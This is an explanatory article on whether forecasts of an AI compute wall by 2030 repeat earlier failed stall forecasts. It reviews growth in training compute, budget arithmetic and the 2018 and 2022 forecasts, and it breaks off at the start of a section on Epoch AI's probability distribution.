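# Whether arguments for an AI compute wall by 2030 repeat or improve on earlier failed stall forecasts

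## How AI compute has grown and what counts as a stall

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train and run AI systems, and also the hardware that performs it. The compute used to train the largest AI models has multiplied several-fold a year, on average, since about 2012. Since 2018, analysts have repeatedly forecast that this growth would soon end, at first because budgets would run out and later because chips, training text or electricity would. Growth continued, though more slowly than the trend the first forecasters started from. Newer arguments put the end around 2030, at a limit often called a compute wall.

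### What training compute measures

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, the developer feeds in examples, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of data. Each step consists of additions and multiplications, which researchers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose databases supply much of the evidence in this debate, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2e25 FLOP. The notation 2e25 means 2 followed by 25 zeros.

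Developers seldom publish how many operations they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. They can multiply the operations that one training example requires by the number of examples, or multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time, and a guess at the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applied both methods to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that trained on two graphics chips for five to six days, and got about 5e17 FLOP each way. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to establish a trend over many years but too coarse to rank two models of similar size.

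Developers keep using more compute because larger training runs have fairly predictably produced better models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that increases in scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. Much of the rest came from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Predictability also helps a company decide what to pay for. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can forecast a model's strength from its pretraining loss, a measure of how well it compresses text after the first stage of training.

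### The trend since 2012

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or risen roughly tenfold each year. The post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, and that figure appears in early commentary and in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which recorded it a day after the post was published. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned to play Go. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period. Training compute had grown at roughly that slower pace from 1959 to 2012.

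Better chips explain only part of the jump. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but the largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, and OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. If compute had been growing faster than people realized, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain.

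The tenfold pace did not last. A forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the record for training compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the earlier trend implied about ten doublings. Epoch AI, using a much larger dataset, found a milder slowdown. Among models in the top ten for training compute at release, growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2 times a year. For all notable models, it averaged 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024. Epoch AI recommended 4 to 5 times a year as the summary figure. Its more recent estimate for the largest language models is about 5 times a year since 2020 (range 4 to 6).

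AlphaGo Zero accounts for much of the difference between the forum post's growth estimate and Epoch AI's. It used most of its compute to simulate games to learn from, and Epoch AI excluded it and a sister system as unrepresentative. Including both gives growth of 3.3 times a year after 2018. The forum post measured from the AlphaGo Zero peak, so it showed almost no growth. Epoch AI suggests a plausible explanation for the slowdown: early experiments were small relative to the available hardware, while growth beyond about 1e22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

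Real models fit the lower figure better. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3e23 FLOP to train. If compute had grown 4 to 5 times a year from there, the largest model of March 2023 would have needed 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP, and GPT-4 took 2e25. At the tenfold annual rate of 2018, it would have needed about 2e26.

A stall forecast is a prediction that fast growth in AI compute will end or slow sharply by a stated date. It needs a growth rate as well as a date. Anyone who said in 2018 that tenfold growth could not continue was right almost at once, but anyone who said growth would fall back to the pace of chip improvement was wrong, at least through 2025. There is less public evidence after that because the leading companies disclose little about their newest models.

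### Three quantities that go by the name of AI compute

Forecasters often use "AI compute" to mean any of three quantities. One is the compute used in the largest single training run, which OpenAI charted in 2018. The largest known run trained xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5e26 FLOP.

A company's compute stock is all the AI chips it has in operation, whether it owns or rents them. Analysts express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's stock at about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

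The world's total stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

A company's stock of chips is measured in operations per second, while a training run is measured in total operations. One H100 performs about 1e15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. If OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 had reached a third of their peak speed and all worked on one run, they would have finished GPT-4's entire training calculation in about ten hours. Nobody trains a model that way, and most of a company's compute goes to other work. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference, which means running finished models for users. Even within research, Denain and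 Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the runs that produced released models took only about 10 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, the generation of artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23 and 12 percent.

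These quantities can therefore move in different directions. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new techniques for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. These techniques gave better returns than a larger first stage, and OpenAI lacked the time to apply them at GPT-4.5's scale. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion a year. Tracking only flagship models would have shown a fall in training compute during a building boom.

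Anthropic's record in 2026 looks similar. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Yet Kaplan says that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 1e26 FLOP, less than a fifth of Grok 4's total. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out that the company's largest models used more.

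The largest training runs can also grow faster than the world's stock of AI compute. A company that uses a tenth of its research compute for final training runs could make the next one several times larger without adding chips, by cutting back on experiments. A company can, for a while, expand its own stock faster than the world's grows by taking a larger share of the total, as OpenAI did when it quadrupled its stock in 2025. A slowdown in the growth of the world's stock would therefore affect the largest training runs only after a delay, perhaps of several years.

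### The budget argument

Several stall forecasts rest on the same arithmetic about money. Suppose the compute in the largest training run grows g times a year. Suppose also that price-performance, the calculation a dollar buys, improves p times a year. The cost of the largest run then grows g/p times a year. If the run costs C today and B is the most that anyone will pay, the cost reaches the ceiling after t years, where C × (g/p)^t = B. Solving for t gives:

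t = log(B/C) / (log g − log p)

Carey (2018) applied this reasoning to OpenAI's trend in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, within two months of the trend's publication. Researchers can also measure the ratio g/p directly as the growth in cost, without separate guesses about compute and chips. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016.

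The table applies the formula to a made-up case, changing one assumption at a time. In the starting case, the largest run costs $100 million, the ceiling is $10 billion, compute grows fourfold a year and chips give 1.3 times more calculation per dollar each year.

| Assumption | Years until the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.1 |
| Ceiling twice as high | 4.7 |
| Ceiling ten times as high | 6.1 |
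| Today's cost a tenth as large | 6.1 |
| Compute grows tenfold a year | 2.3 |
| Compute grows twofold a year | 10.7 |

In the starting case, the cost of a run roughly triples every year, so a forecaster who sets the ceiling three times too low is wrong by about one year, and one who sets it ten times too low is wrong by about two. An error in today's cost has the same effect, since only the ratio of B to C enters the formula. An error in g matters more because it compounds every year. Halving g from four to two cuts the yearly rise in cost from a factor of 3.1 to 1.5 and moves the date more than six years later. If g fell to p, the cost would stop rising and never reach the ceiling.

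Compute keeps growing after spending reaches the ceiling. A developer that spends B on its largest run every year still gets p times as much computation as the year before, so in the example growth slows from 4x to 1.3x a year. The budget argument can establish only this sharp slowdown, even if all its inputs are right.

The formula also assumes that developers keep the same growth rate, g, until they run out of money, and only then slow down. Companies may instead slow down earlier as their bills rise. In that case, the forecast date would pass without a visible stall, even though budgets had limited growth. After 2018, growth fell from tenfold to 4 or 5 times a year, which delayed every date based on the old trend, whatever the cause of the slowdown.

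### Elastic and fixed limits

The ceiling B is a single number in the formula, but in practice people can raise it. An elastic constraint is a limit that moves when people spend more or have more time, while a fixed constraint is one they cannot move. For example, a bakery that sells out every morning can make more loaves by buying a second oven and hiring another baker, so its limit on loaves is elastic, though the oven may take two months to arrive. The time the dough needs to rise is close to fixed, because spending more does not shorten it.

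Those two months are a lead time, the gap between deciding to build something and being able to use it. Because of lead times, a limit that is fixed over one year can be raised over five. For example, Epoch AI judged in 2024 that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity than existing plans allowed for, provided it planned three to five years ahead.

Critics of the arguments for a compute wall by 2030 say they repeat the mistake of earlier forecasters, who treated the budgets or factory output of their day as fixed, only for investors and manufacturers to increase both. Defenders answer that spending can raise such limits only while there is more money to bring in. In 2018, OpenAI could point out that training hardware cost a few million dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. In 2026, capital expenditure on AI, which pays for chips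 and data centers, is itself approaching $1 trillion a year. The two sides disagree over whether spending can multiply again, and whether power stations and chip factories can expand fast enough to keep compute growing at its recent pace.

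## The 2018 forecast that budgets would end the trend

In July 2018, Ryan Carey, then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asked how long anyone could afford to continue the trend that OpenAI had charted. He concluded that it could last another 3.5 to 10 years at most. He also asked which milestones the trend would pass before the money ran out, such as the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years.

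### Carey's inputs

Carey's budget formula started from the cost of AlphaGo Zero, the largest experiment in OpenAI's data, which he put at about $10 million based on two estimates. First, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, which built the system, had said that it trained on hardware worth up to $35 million. Other projects used that hardware too, so Carey inferred a cost of $10 million to $30 million. Second, renting the same chips at Google's public prices would have cost $35 million, but Carey guessed that Google paid about a tenth of that. This put the final run at about $3 million and the whole experiment, including earlier trial runs, at $3 million to $10 million.

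Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a given amount of calculation was falling much more slowly. Over the previous quarter century the price had fallen tenfold every 4 years, but more recently it appeared to be falling tenfold only every 12. Using these two rates as a range, Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

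Carey set one spending ceiling for companies and another for the US government. Amazon and Google, the largest corporate spenders, each had a research and development budget of roughly $20 billion a year, and he assumed a company could at most spend all of it on one experiment. The government had spent about 1 percent of GDP on the Manhattan Project at its peak and about half that on NASA during the Apollo program. One percent of GDP in 2018 was about $200 billion.

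A company would therefore reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. If new hardware made calculation 1,000 times cheaper than the price trend implied, either could continue for another 3 to 4 years, which gave Carey his outer limit of ten years. For the trend to last much longer, the economy would have to grow tenfold a year. He described all these figures as upper bounds because the trend could end earlier if AI research proved less useful than people expected.

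### An arithmetic slip

Carey's third footnote, which derives the rise in cost, contains an error. Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold every 0.969 years. A price that falls tenfold every 12 years falls by one-twelfth of a factor of ten each year. Carey subtracted the second number from the first and inverted the result:

1 / (0.969 − 1/12) = 1.13 years

But 0.969 is a number of years per factor of ten, and 1/12 is a number of factors of ten per year. The subtraction is like taking miles per hour away from hours per mile. Compute grows by 1/0.969, or 1.032, factors of ten a year, and the price trend should come off that figure:

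1 / (1.032 − 1/12) = 1.05 years

With the faster fall in prices, the same correction shortens 1.39 years to 1.28, so costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. They reach the company limit after about 3.5 to 4.2 years, in 2022, and the government limit after 4.5 to 5.5 years.

The slip had little effect because 0.969 is so close to 1 that it barely differs from its reciprocal. At other growth rates, the error would matter a great deal. If compute grew fourfold a year, Carey's version of the formula would show costs rising tenfold every 0.6 to 0.7 years, much faster than compute, even though chips were getting cheaper. Anyone who updates his forecast with a lower growth rate has to correct the footnote first.

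### The forecast at the growth rate that followed

Compute then grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, or 3.3 if Epoch AI's data include AlphaGo Zero and its sister system. The table uses Carey's starting cost, price trends and ceilings, and changes only the growth rate of compute. Ranges are in years after July 2018, with the first figure assuming the slower fall in prices and the second the faster one.

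| Case | Years for costs to rise tenfold | Years to $20 billion | Years to $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey's published arithmetic | 1.13–1.39 | 3.7–4.6 | 4.9–6.0 |
| Corrected, same growth | 1.05–1.28 | 3.5–4.2 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Compute grows 5 times a year | 1.62–2.23 | 5.4–7.4 | 7.0–9.6 |
| Compute grows 4 times a year | 1.93–2.84 | 6.4–9.4 | 8.3–12.2 |
| Compute grows 3.3 times a year | 2.30–3.72 | 7.6–12.3 | 9.9–16.0 |

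At fourfold growth, a company reaches the $20 billion ceiling between late 2024 and late 2027. Cost data collected since the 2018 forecast support this version. Fourfold growth with Carey's price trends implies that costs multiply by 2.2 to 3.3 each year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues measured a factor of 2.4. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a factor of about 2.8, and Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Fortune (2024) that costs were roughly tripling.

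The last row is arguably the fairest. Carey's starting cost is that of AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI's fourfold growth rate excludes that system. A forecast that starts from an unusually large experiment should use a growth rate measured from the same point. Doing so moves the company limit to between early 2026 and late 2030.

### What the largest runs cost in 2025 and 2026

No known training run has cost close to $20 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date, using Epoch AI's database. As of July 2026, that run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. The estimates count only hardware depreciation and energy, so they are lower than the cost of renting the chips.

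A second estimate uses rental prices. Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars by dividing a model's training compute by the speed its chips reach in practice, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. They assume chips reach 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in ordinary training and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $120 million to $560 million. According to Kaplan, most 2026 Claude models used less compute than that. Grok 4, five times as large, would cost about $600 million to $2.8 billion, and somewhat more after allowing for its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that uses chips less efficiently.

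Some well-known models cost much less. Anthropic put the cost of Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, at a few tens of millions of dollars, according to Willison's blog (2025). In the LessWrong discussion under backslashN's post, Nesov used a figure of 3e26 FLOP for the stronger Claude Fable 5.0, which would cost between $360 million and $1.7 billion at the same rental rates.

Optimistic forecasts of spending also missed by a wide margin. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested in August 2023 that a $10 billion model might exist by 2025. Epoch AI came closer with its 2024 projection that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

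These costs are for a single final run, whereas Carey's $10 million included the experiments before it. A like-for-like comparison would add the cost of the experiments behind each modern model, but companies don't report that figure. It can't exceed a company's total research budget. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If half goes to research, as it did in 2025, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on research compute in 2026.

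A single company's research compute has therefore probably passed Carey's corporate ceiling, within the period that the corrected forecast gives for fourfold growth. This shows that $20 billion was never a limit on what a technology company could spend on AI, but it does not confirm the forecast, because the $25 billion would pay for many projects and Carey's ceiling applied to one. Carey generously assumed that one experiment could absorb an entire research budget, but he kept that budget at its 2017 size. OpenAI had no such budget in 2017, and Anthropic did not yet exist. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, as You found.

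### Scoring the forecast

Carey claimed that the 2018 trend could not last beyond 3.5 to 10 years, and he was right. Growth fell well below tenfold a year soon after he wrote, though researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were still extrapolating the old trend in 2022. The claim was safe because, at the corrected rate, an experiment that cost $10 million in 2018 would have cost $10 trillion by about 2025. Setting the spending ceiling a hundred times too low would have changed the predicted end date by only two to two and a half years.

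Carey's claim held, but not for the reason he gave. He expected spending to follow the trend until it hit a budget ceiling, but the trend broke while the largest runs still cost a tiny fraction of $20 billion. Nobody has yet tested that ceiling on a single run, so the end of the trend is not evidence that he set it at the right level.

Readers often drew a stronger conclusion from the article, that AI compute would soon stall. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, summarized Carey as showing that even companies the size of Google and Amazon could sustain the trend for only about 2.5 more years. The post predicted that larger projects would then have to wait for the slow fall in hardware prices. Carey gave this reading some support by writing that Moore's Law might "come back to the fore" once the trend ended.

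That forecast failed. It implied that by late 2021 compute would be growing only as fast as chips got cheaper, which on Carey's figures means by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 a year. But GPT-4, released in March 2023, used more than 60 times the compute of GPT-3. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 25 times the compute of GPT-4, which is about fourfold growth a year.

The forum post wrongly assumed that AI spending would have to displace other research, which firms would resist. The writer warned in a footnote that this could prove wrong if firms kept raising their total budgets. Amazon and Google were already doing so. The writer also expected a project to match eighteen years of human brain activity, estimated at roughly 1e25 FLOP, within five years even if growth slowed. GPT-4 passed that mark after four years.

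The fixed budget explains why the forecast failed for company-wide spending. Carey's dates for a single run were wrong more because the forecast assumed growth would stay at tenfold until the money ran out. Predicting a date from today's growth rate carries the same risk whether the limit is money, electricity or chips.

### Brockman's five more years

Two weeks before Carey's article appeared, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief technology officer, made the opposite forecast to Congress. After describing the 3.5-month doubling, he said, "we expect this to continue for the next five years" (hearing transcript, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). He said hardware that already worked would be enough, without breakthroughs such as quantum computing. He compared the growth since 2012 to extending a phone battery's life from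 one day to 800 years, and said five more years would extend it to 100 million years.

The comparison implies a further 125,000-fold increase by mid-2023. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's count, or about 1.6e23 FLOP, so the largest training run would have reached about 2e28 FLOP. GPT-4, the largest known model at that date, used a thousandth of that, and Grok 4, two years later, used a fortieth.

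Carey called the prediction bold in a footnote. On his published figures, private companies would have dropped out before the five years were up, and the government could have continued for at most another year. His corrected figures make the trend even harder to sustain, with a run on Brockman's trend in mid-2023 costing between about $80 billion and $550 billion. Brockman could have answered that new chips would lower the price, and OpenAI was tracking more than 45 hardware startups at the time. But to cut the cost of such a run to $1 billion, the startups would have had to make computation at least 80 times cheaper than Carey's price trends allowed.

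In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman gave Congress a weaker forecast alongside the strong one. He expected the trend to continue but did not say for how long. He applied the five-year period to a separate claim, that existing methods allowed "substantial increases in compute each year." This weaker forecast came true, as compute grew far more slowly than the trend he had described aloud but far faster than chips got cheaper.

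In May 2026, OpenAI's president, Brockman, testified in court that the company had spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 and expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, Quartz (2026) reported. Its spending would have grown by an average factor of about 2.3 a year. By Carey's corrected figures, the 2018 trend required the cost of the largest experiment to grow by a factor of 6 to 9 a year.

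## The 2022 forecast of limits on cost, chips and parallel training

In January 2022, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) returned to Carey's question of how long the 2018 trend could last. In *AI and Compute*, which has the same title as OpenAI's post, Lohn and Musser (2022) assumed that training compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months and looked for what would stop it. They found that training would become too expensive, that the world would not have enough AI chips, and that the chips working on one model would spend too much time passing data to one another. They expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it had not done so already.

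Of the three limits, only cost concerned budgets. By the start of 2022, a stall forecast already rested on chip output and engineering as well as money, so the history of these forecasts is not a simple shift from worries about budgets to worries about power stations and chip factories.

### Cost

Lohn and Musser based their prices on what Google charged to rent its TPU v3, an AI chip. At full speed, $450 bought about one petaFLOPS-day, which is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. At that price, GPT-3, which took roughly 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, would have cost $1.65 million to train. They thought $4.6 million was more realistic, since no chip runs at full speed throughout training, but they kept their estimates low to avoid exaggerating the slowdown they forecast.

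A model on the trendline at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. On the trendline, the cost then doubles every 3.4 months. The table compares this cost with the projects that Lohn and Musser chose as benchmarks. The last column instead starts from GPT-3's actual compute and uses the growth of 4 to 5 times a year that Epoch AI later measured. Both columns hold prices constant.

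| Benchmark | Cost | Date on the 2018 trendline | Date at 4 to 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 | Early to late 2025 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 | Early to late 2026 |
| One year of the Apollo program, scaled to today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 | Early 2028 to mid-2029 |
| US GDP | About $26 trillion in 2026 | June 2026 | Late 2030 to mid-2032 |

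Cheaper chips hardly change the dates on the 2018 trendline. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the largest model would cost more than US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027. Compute on the trendline grows more than elevenfold a year, so even the faster doubling, a 1.4-fold gain each year, offsets little of that growth. Errors in the benchmarks also change the dates little. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's yearly cost at 2.2 percent of GDP, more than four times Carey's figure, but using Carey's figure would move the date by only about seven months.

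Prices fell faster than in the two-year case. At the H100 rental rates Denain and Wu use, a petaFLOPS-day costs $36 to $72 if the chips run at full speed, between a sixth and a twelfth of what Lohn and Musser assumed. Some of that gap reflects discounts. In a follow-up report, *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) noted that eight of Nvidia's A100 chips rented for $32.77 an hour at full price and $11.57 with a three-year commitment.

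Models fell below the trendline long before their costs reached any of the benchmarks. In October 2024, a model on the trendline would have cost as much as a year of Apollo. The largest model then on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which took about 5e25 FLOP, or $260 million at Lohn and Musser's price. Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as physicists had spent finding the Higgs boson. As with Carey's ceilings, developers have not come close enough to this limit to test it.

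### Chips

Lohn and Musser based their estimate of chip supply on sales of GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI work. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs in the second quarter of 2021. At that rate, Nvidia's share of about 15 percent came to 75 million a year. Data centers brought in 37 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assumed that 37 percent of its chips, or 28 million, went to data centers. Since Nvidia had about 80 percent of the data-center market, they estimated that the whole industry would supply about 35 million a year.

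They then assumed that each chip lasts three years and sustains 163 trillion operations a second, a speed that researchers had reached on the A100. At that speed, 105 million chips would perform about 1.6e30 FLOP in three years. The trendline reaches that amount in December 2025, when a single model would need every data-center accelerator in the world for three years. Having ten times as many chips would delay that date only to December 2026.

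Lohn and Musser thought their chip count was too high. Data-center chips cost more than gaming chips, so 37 percent of revenue meant fewer than 37 percent of units. Many of the chips also ran finished models instead of training new ones, and Nvidia had claimed that running models took 80 to 90 percent of AI compute.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. At a third of their peak speed, these could together perform about 6.7e21 operations a second, roughly 40 percent of what Lohn and Musser had assumed. A year earlier, when the stock was a third as large, their figure would have been about seven times too high. The gap narrowed because chip makers expanded production. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that manufacturers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

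The chip forecast therefore failed because it overestimated how fast demand would grow, not because it misjudged the supply. Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP, or 0.25% of what the world's chips at the end of 2025 could perform in a year. If compute grew 4 to 5 times a year from Grok 4's level, rather than elevenfold, it would reach the limit of 1.6e30 FLOP in 2030 or 2031. A larger stock of chips would push that date back further.

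Lohn and Musser did not estimate how fast chip factories could expand, and a tenfold margin for error seemed to make that estimate unnecessary. It was unnecessary for a trendline that doubles every 3.4 months. But if compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, only about twice as fast as chip output has grown recently, the date when chip supply becomes a limit depends largely on how fast factories can expand.

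### Traffic between processors

Lohn and Musser gave no date for their engineering limit, which concerns how training is divided among many chips. If a model fits in one chip's memory, developers can put a full copy on every chip, give each copy different examples, and average the adjustments after every step. The chips then need to communicate only once per step.

By 2021, the largest models no longer fit on one server, so developers also had to split up the model itself. They put successive layers of the network on different servers and divided each layer among the chips inside a server, which must exchange partial results every time data passes through the layer. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from 2021, took up 280 GPUs, with its layers spread across 35 servers and eight GPUs sharing each layer. Lohn and Musser write that eight copies ran at once and that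 the model used 4,480 GPUs in total. They do not explain why this is twice the 2,240 GPUs that eight copies would occupy.

As the number of chips grows, they spend more time waiting for one another's results. Lohn and Musser called this traffic between chips "arguably the main impediment" to larger models and noted that some experts doubted whether developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips than they already used.

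This is the limit that developers most clearly overcame. xAI trained Grok-3, released in February 2025, on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's dataset *Compute-intensive models*. That is 22 times as many chips as Lohn and Musser reported for Megatron-Turing, and each chip was faster. The capacity of the largest single data center rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, also according to Epoch AI. Owners divide such sites among many jobs, so 760,000 is the capacity one run could draw on, not the amount any run used.

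Developers extended parallel training in several ways, and one of the most important was to increase model size more slowly than compute. In 2021, Google trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed larger ones because it learned from more text. This result changed how developers used compute. Lohn estimated in 2023 that training a trillion-parameter model would have cost about $25 million under the older approach and about $650 million under Chinchilla's. For a given budget, the best model was therefore much smaller than Lohn and Musser had expected and needed much more text.

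This eased the problem of traffic between chips. A larger model needs more chips per copy, and those chips must communicate constantly, whereas developers can spread extra text over more copies, which compare results once per step. Adding copies helps only up to a point, after which processing more examples in each step improves the model very little.

Developers also trained models for longer, which raises compute without adding chips. Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Training time may soon stop growing, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on the current trend the largest models will reach that length around 2027.

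Developers can also add chips by connecting several data centers. By 2025, OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 and Google had trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across more than one cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. In 2022, Lohn and Musser had treated a model that spanned 35 servers as a sign of strain.

### The estimate for GPT-4

Lohn and Musser also estimated what it would take to train GPT-4, more than a year before OpenAI released it. They defined GPT-4 as a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3. Using a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for the least compute a language model of a given size needs, they estimated that training would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9e25 FLOP. That would occupy 7,600 GPUs for a year and cost about $200 million.

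Epoch AI later put GPT-4 at about 2e25 FLOP, half their figure, which is close for a forecast of an unreleased model. In 2023, Lohn used OpenAI's statement that the model cost $100 million to estimate that it took between 1.4e25 and 4.1e25 FLOP.

The compute forecast for GPT-4 was close partly by luck. Lohn and Musser had assumed a model with 17.5 trillion parameters. From the 2023 compute estimate, Lohn calculated that GPT-4 would have 327 billion to 550 billion parameters if it were a single dense network, between a thirtieth and a fiftieth of the number they had assumed. OpenAI apparently trained a far smaller model on far more text, and the two differences nearly canceled out in the total compute.

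The same calculation for a model with 100 trillion parameters gave 83,000 GPUs running for a year at a cost of over $2 billion. At the speed Lohn and Musser assumed, that is about 4.3e26 FLOP. They described the price as very high but "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state." Three years later, a private company trained Grok-3 with about 4.6e26 FLOP.

### Whether the trend had already ended

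The report gives conflicting evidence about whether the 2018 trend still held. Its introduction says that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. A few pages later, Lohn and Musser calculate that the trendline implied a model using 20,000 petaFLOPS-days on the day GPT-3 came out, more than five times what GPT-3 used. They also calculate that a trillion-parameter model would have been a year behind the trend if one had appeared in October 2021.

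The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* had argued in spring 2021 that the trend ended around the time OpenAI described it. The writer used hardware and running time to estimate the compute of each large model released since then, and none had used much more than AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trendline until spring 2021 would have required a model about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion.

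The conclusion depended heavily on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game *StarCraft II*. An earlier estimate on the same forum had put its training at 2.4e24 FLOP, roughly on the trend, by assuming that 600 versions had each trained for 14 days on 16 of Google's chips. The 2021 post's writer replied that 14 days was the length of the whole project, in which many versions trained one after another, and used figures from DeepMind's later *Nature* paper to get 2e23. Another commenter then pointed out a mix-up between single chips and boards that hold several, which cut the figure to 6e22. The first and last estimates differ by a factor of 40, enough to change whether the trend had lasted until 2019.

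The post started from AlphaGo Zero, which made the slowdown look more severe than it was. AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier system, and by Epoch AI's count no one published another model of similar size until Google's Meena in 2020. A commenter relayed a suggestion from gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that disrupted chip supplies might explain part of the pause and that the effect could be temporary. Another doubted that companies would pay for much larger models unless existing ones earned money. Growth then picked up, and GPT-4 used more than 100 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

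By the end of 2023, Lohn had firmer evidence of a slowdown. He fitted a straight growth line and a bent one to Epoch AI's data on models that set a compute record or used at least a tenth of the compute of the previous record holder. The bent line fit far better: by one statistical test, the odds that the straight line was the better description were one in fifty million. This supports his and Musser's 2022 judgment that growth would "slow rather than end abruptly," the part of their forecast that held up best.

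Lohn also suggested that companies were becoming reluctant to spend more. He pointed to the gaps between OpenAI's models, which had grown from 250 days to 500 and then to about 1,000, and found it believable that the company was not training GPT-5. Spending kept rising. Grok-3 appeared 23 months after GPT-4 and used about 22 times as much compute, which is fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the cost of training the largest language models has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Growth continued after the bend that Lohn found, but at a slower rate.

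### A probability distribution for the slowdown

In 2022, Epoch AI researchers instead gave odds for when fast growth would end. They reused Carey's budget method but replaced the 3.4-month doubling time with the six-month doubling time (fourfold growth a year) they had found in their own data. They also assumed that growth would fall back to the pace of Moore's law once spending could no longer keep up. For each of three scenarios, they gave a central date and a range around it.

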